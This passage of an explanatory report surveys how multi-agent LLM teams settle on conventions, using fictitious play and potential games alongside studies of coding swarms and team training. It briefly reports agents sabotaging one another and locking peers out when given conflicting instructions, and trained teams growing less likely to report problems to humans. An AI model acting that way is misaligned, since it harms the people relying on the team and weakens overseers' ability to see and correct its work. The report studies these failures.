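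The dissenters' positions also mattered. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median ranged from 3% to 35% depending on how well connected they were. A test in which everyone can meet everyone may therefore overstate how firmly a deployed team will hold a convention. Limiting who can meet whom can also help a group agree in the first place. Large, fully connected Llama groups never settled on a convention for one pair of words, but groups on the two networks with the most even connections did so in every run.

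### Changing in two steps

A pair can sometimes change conventions more easily by going through a third one. In the penalty game with k at −100, an agent that samples ten rounds will switch directly from X to Y only if all ten show Y. But one error can move the pair from X to the old layout, and two more can move it from there to Y. The indirect route is easier because combining the old layout with either new one is less harmful than combining X with Y.

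Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, looked for indirect routes between conventions in four language models. The critical mass depended on both the old and new conventions, and often on the direction of change. For one pair of conventions in DeepSeek groups, it was 3% in one direction and over 63% in the other. Passing through a third convention sometimes reduced the commitment needed, or allowed a change that no direct attempt could achieve. But fewer than one in ten routes with a single intermediate step needed less commitment in total than the direct change.

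A group led through an intermediate convention may also stay there. Merely having a third option available could raise or lower the critical mass. When the researchers withdrew the committed agents early, the group ended up on an option nobody intended in 3% to 13% of cases. Flint and colleagues suggest that operators could use intermediate conventions to lead a group away from an undesirable one, though all the conventions they tested had the same payoff.

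### Moving a team to a better convention

An operator who controls the whole team can change the convention without a critical mass by telling every agent to switch in the same round, so the team never fails to match. The instruction should stay in place until the agents' own records support the new convention, which will take longer for agents that remember more rounds.

The critical mass matters when the operator controls only some of the agents. The fictitious-play benchmark predicts that one committed agent in a team of ten would be enough to move the others from CSV to JSON, while a stag hunt would need about four. Neither the human figure of 25% nor an average across models is a reliable estimate of the critical mass for a particular language model. The operator would have to repeatedly test the actual model with the actual pair of conventions and pattern of contacts, because chance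 has a large effect in small groups. The operator should also test the reverse change, since a convention that is easy to establish may be equally easy to replace.

None of these experiments tested the case an operator would care about most, in which the new convention has a higher payoff than the old one. With a five-round window, fictitious play predicts that doubling the new convention's payoff cuts the critical mass from about 16.5% to 3%. The actual reduction could be much smaller if models respond weakly to payoffs, as several did in Huynh and colleagues' games.

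## Do working agent teams share one payoff, and do they settle?

The conventions described so far mostly formed in games that researchers designed. Monderer and Shapley's theorem covers a working team only if its agents all receive the same payoff, or have the best responses they would have if they did. They must also play the same game every round, see what the others did, and know what each joint action earns. The format game meets all four conditions by construction, but few working teams do.

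### What coding agents share and see

Two agents can work on one codebase without sharing a payoff. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies programmers who each give a request to their own coding agent. One codebase could satisfy both requests, but each agent is responsible only for its own request. It also may not know the other agent exists, in which case it can't form beliefs about that agent.

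Even agents that know about each other often can't see each other's choices in time. Coding agents usually work on separate branches, which are private copies of the code, and their work is combined only when somebody merges the branches. *CooperBench* (2026) tests pairs of agents that work this way. In early versions, many didn't coordinate until they had started writing code. Once the prompt explained that their branches would be merged, most coordinated while planning. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) offers a shared record of which agent has claimed which task. The record is stored alongside the code, so agents receive it whenever they fetch the latest version.

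Agents know the payoffs only as well as their instructions describe them. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), Claude agents that separately wrote parts of the same program did worse than a single agent that wrote all of it. Giving them a fuller specification helped most. Software that detected conflicts between the parts did not improve the merges. Part of the difference in performance remained even when the separate agents saw the same setup code as the single agent, so missing information was not the only cause.

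Repetition is the hardest condition to meet, because each merged change alters the next choice. Baudin and Laraki's stochastic games are a closer match than a single repeated game, but their theorem requires that every state can recur, and a growing project never returns to an earlier version of its code. Choices about how to work do recur, such as how to name branches, when to merge and whom to ask before editing a file, so conventions are most likely to form around them.

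Agents also form such conventions outside designed games. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructs an unintended episode in which agents from an OpenAI evaluation wrote to a public wiki. Within a day, they converged on shared formats for coordinating their work. Lütje found no robust link between coordination and documented progress, although the archive doesn't show whether the agents' answers were correct.

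A designer can also impose a convention. When an engineer at Anthropic had 16 agents work on one codebase, each agent claimed a task by creating a lock file for it. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. The agents could therefore avoid collisions without having to learn from earlier ones.

### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. To add code, an agent opened a pull request, a request to merge its changes into the main version. Anthropic measured what share of these requests the swarm merged, and how much of the code in a typical agent's files came from other agents.

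In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged few of them. They edited the same files, their changes conflicted, and they abandoned the requests. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but they avoided conflicts by hardly touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and merged most of their requests. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them the chief executive, had little effect.

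Editing only one's own files could be a poor convention. If all the other agents do this, an agent that starts editing their files risks conflicts and may gain little, like a hunter who goes after the stag alone. But Anthropic didn't show that more sharing would have produced a better game. All the games were bad, including those by Sonnet 5. It is also unclear whether the agents learned to keep to their own files by watching one another or kept to them from the start.

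Several of Anthropic's other experiments also failed, for different reasons. The table sorts these failures and the unmerged requests by whether fictitious play could produce them.

| What happened | Kind of failure | Could fictitious play produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Older models left most pull requests unmerged | Miscoordination | Yes, early in a run, but rarely forever |
| 18 of 30 agents gave a branch the same name | Miscoordination from a shared habit | Yes, if they start with the same beliefs |
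| All agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma defected at the same time | Conflict between private payoffs | Yes, from round 1 |
| Agents sent 2.4 million requests to a job queue that accepted 117 jobs | Conflict between private payoffs | Yes, if each agent gains by sending more |
| Groups voted for the worse of two options | Shared error | Not in a single vote |

The 30 agents ran on the same model and started at the same time. Two agents selected at random would have chosen the same branch name at least 35% of the time. Players using fictitious play with identical beliefs would also clash, and could keep switching names together. In practice, an agent that sees a name is taken can pick another.

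In the voting experiment, groups of four discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but the facts that only individual agents knew, taken together, favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, but the other models' groups did so in only 17% to 36%, less often than if they had tossed a coin.

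Fictitious play doesn't explain this result, because the agents voted only once and didn't know which option was better. But it could preserve the mistake if they voted repeatedly. When the other three agents vote for the worse option, a fourth vote can't change the result, so an agent gains nothing by dissenting, even if it knows which option is better.

Running the same model doesn't give agents the same payoff either. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. No outcome could satisfy all three instructions. The agents began to sabotage one another's work, and most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Every model got the same instructions, so no one could have predicted from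 the instructions alone how a run would end.

### One agent for each user

Agents that serve different users are a less extreme case, since their users' requests compete but allow for compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams with one agent per user to a single coordinator that served everyone. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a budget for running jobs, programmers sharing a queue for merging code, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and friends sharing an order or a booking.

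Coordinators did better than teams in all four settings. With the shared budget, Opus 5 coordinators reached 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for teams whose agents could message one another and 7% for teams whose agents could not. In the shared orders and bookings, coordinators honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

Most of the fixes that worked restored one of the theory's conditions. In the budget setting, each agent knew which of its own user's jobs mattered, but no agent was responsible for the total. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to maximise the combined value. With four or eight users, these teams did better than the coordinator. In the merge queue, the missing condition was knowledge of the payoffs, and teams improved when every agent was told which changes the release manager considered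 most important.

The personal assistants couldn't see one another's choices in time. In at least 94% of the team episodes that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed it, but that agent had received the message before committing in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the check. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

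In the clinic, by contrast, missing information didn't explain most of the failures. Opus 5 teams often failed to book a patient in time when the facts about the patient's urgency arrived over several calls. In 57% of these failures, the agent handling the patient had all the facts, but it often booked a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller largely fixed the problem.

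The table shows results with the strongest fix in two of the settings. The merge queue figures are shares of the best possible value, and the clinic figures are shares of urgent patients booked in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

| Setting and model | One coordinator | Team | Team with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge queue, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Merge queue, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 97% |
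| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% | 91.8% |

Fictitious play poorly explains why many agents in the budget setting did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. An agent might leave the work to its teammates if they all shared one payoff, but these agents each had their own user's jobs to run, so doing nothing was unlikely to be a best response. Each episode started afresh, so the experiments show how teams behave when they first meet, not what they would learn over many episodes.

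Other comparisons also find that teams often do worse than single agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that teams passed fewer tasks than single agents in 12 of 13 combinations of model and subject area, such as airline or retail customer service, by 11 to 81 percentage points. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) compared 260 configurations with equal computing budgets and found that coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps had to be done in order.

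### How often agents fail one another

A team can fail for reasons unrelated to how its agents coordinate. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 records of agent teams into 14 types. About 32% of the failures were of types it calls inter-agent misalignment, such as ignoring a teammate's message. But 13.2 percentage points of that came from agents whose actions didn't match their reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone. That leaves about 19% of failures in which the problem was more clearly between agents. The teams used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the proportions may have changed.

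None of the 14 failure types describes a team that coordinates smoothly on a poor convention. Studying failed runs is unlikely to reveal such a team, because it may pass its tests. In the format game, a pair that always chooses CSV has a working pipeline, and an observer would notice the problem only by knowing that JSON scores higher. The taxonomy is therefore better evidence that miscoordination is common than that poor conventions are rare.

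### When payoffs are nearly shared

Many teams have payoffs that are mostly shared, with small private differences. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) shows that the convergence theorem still holds approximately for such teams. The paper measures how far a game is from the closest potential game by comparing what an agent gains in each game when it alone makes the same change of action. The distance, δ, is the largest difference between those gains for any agent and any change.

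Suppose that, in the format game, matching on CSV saves agent 2 some tokens, which gives it a private bonus of 0.4.

| | Agent 2: JSON | Agent 2: CSV |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: JSON | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: CSV | 0, 0 | 1, 1.4 |

The next table follows the agents through all four joint choices, starting and ending with both on JSON. In a potential game, the gains around any such loop must add up to zero, because the potential returns to its starting value.

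| Move | Gain to the agent that moves | Gain in the closest potential game |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 changes to CSV | −2 | −2.1 |
| Agent 2 changes to CSV | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Agent 1 returns to JSON | −1 | −1.1 |
| Agent 2 returns to JSON | 2 | 1.9 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0 |

The actual gains add up to 0.4. Spreading the correction evenly over the four moves changes each gain by 0.1, and no other correction has a smaller maximum, so δ is 0.1. A private payoff doesn't always create a gap. If agent 2 earned the bonus whenever it chose CSV, whatever agent 1 did, the game would have an exact potential and δ would be zero. The moral-hazard game has no gap either.

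Candogan and colleagues adapt the proof for shared payoffs. Late in a run with n agents, the potential at the agents' beliefs rises whenever some agent could gain clearly more than nδ by best-responding. The potential can't rise forever, so beliefs keep returning to points where no agent could gain much more than nδ, which is 0.2 in the example. If the game has a finite number of equilibria and δ is below a threshold that depends on the game, beliefs eventually stay near one equilibrium. Their distance from it shrinks to zero as δ does.

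By Miyasawa's theorem, beliefs would reach an exact equilibrium in an example this small anyway. The result is more useful for larger games, which have no such guarantee, but it weakens as teams grow. With ten agents and the same δ, the permitted gain is 1 per round, equal to the full score for a match on CSV.

Small payoff changes can matter much more in games that are far from any potential game. Candogan and colleagues compare two games with three actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. A match pays each player 1 in the first game and slightly less in the second. Fictitious play that starts from any pure joint choice reaches a pure equilibrium in the first game but can cycle forever in the second. Both games have a δ of at least 0.75, and δ cannot exceed 1 for payoffs in this range.

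A small gap doesn't protect a team from poor conventions. In the example, both agents choosing CSV is still a strict equilibrium, so fictitious players could get stuck there. The gap also weakens the guarantee that log-linear learning favours the best joint choice in the long run. Candogan and colleagues show only that the favoured choices have a potential within 4δ(h − 1) of the highest, where h is the number of joint choices. In the example, that margin is 1.2. The potential is 2 for a match on JSON and 1.2 for a match on CSV, so their result doesn't rule out CSV.

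Calculating δ for a working team requires knowing each agent's payoff from every joint action, which is rarely possible outside small games. Candogan and colleagues also assume that all agents learn by the same rule and leave open what happens when they don't, so their result doesn't cover a team that combines models with different ways of learning.

### Teams trained on one reward

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that in 2025 developers had prompted the models in many agent teams to work together but had not trained them as a team. The team's goal was only an instruction, which each model might follow to a different degree. Training the models on a common reward comes much closer to giving them a shared payoff.

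Some training methods add private rewards. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each agent a weighted team reward plus a local reward for its own role. If each local reward depends only on the agent's own action, the weighted team reward plus all the local rewards is an exact potential for the game. This may not hold when a local reward depends on what teammates do. For example, a tester rewarded for every bug it finds would benefit from a teammate's mistakes.

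*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a team on a collective reward without estimating each agent's contribution. One agent acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same model. After each task, training reinforced or discouraged everything the agents had written, depending on how well the team had done. The average score on 16 new benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps.

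The trained team of a chief executive and up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all 16. Two other models, not trained for this kind of teamwork, did worse as teams than alone on 12 benchmarks each. In coding, the trained team scored lower than a single agent on two of three benchmarks. A single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from doing more work. The team's main advantage was speed, since its agents worked in parallel.

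The teams' habits changed during training. The share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The share of opening plans that gave each agent a different component to build fell from 71% to 36%, as more plans divided the work into building, testing and reviewing. Scores rose alongside these changes, but nobody knows how the best arrangement would have scored. Zarov and colleagues also penalised teams that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed, so the teams didn't choose their size freely.

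A shared reward doesn't by itself lead training to the best convention. Suppose one model plays both sides of the format game and each copy independently chooses JSON with probability q. The average score is

2q² + (1 − q)²

which rises with q only when q is above one third. Training that raises the average score in small steps will therefore move the model towards JSON if q starts above one third and towards CSV if it starts below. This is the same threshold that a fictitious player uses. The model can still learn to choose JSON if training begins with enough successful examples of it, but the shared reward doesn't supply those examples.

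A shared reward also makes it harder to tell which agent helped. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes agents that contribute almost nothing but receive the same credit as their teammates. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces such low contributions to how a widely used training method calculates updates, and reduces the problem by estimating each agent's influence on the result.

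The problem grows with team size, because each agent's reward also reflects the luck of all the others. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested training signals designed to isolate an agent's own contribution. One signal brought no improvement in teams of three. With another, teams of nine learned faster than with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. This kind of slow learning could look like lock-in, although an agent might still be able to raise the score by changing only its own action.

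Training can also produce habits that serve the team's reward but not the people relying on the team. Zarov and colleagues' agents almost always refused harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to humans as training went on. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though they didn't test that explanation. If they are right, a team could reach the best equilibrium for its reward and still settle on a convention that serves its users poorly.
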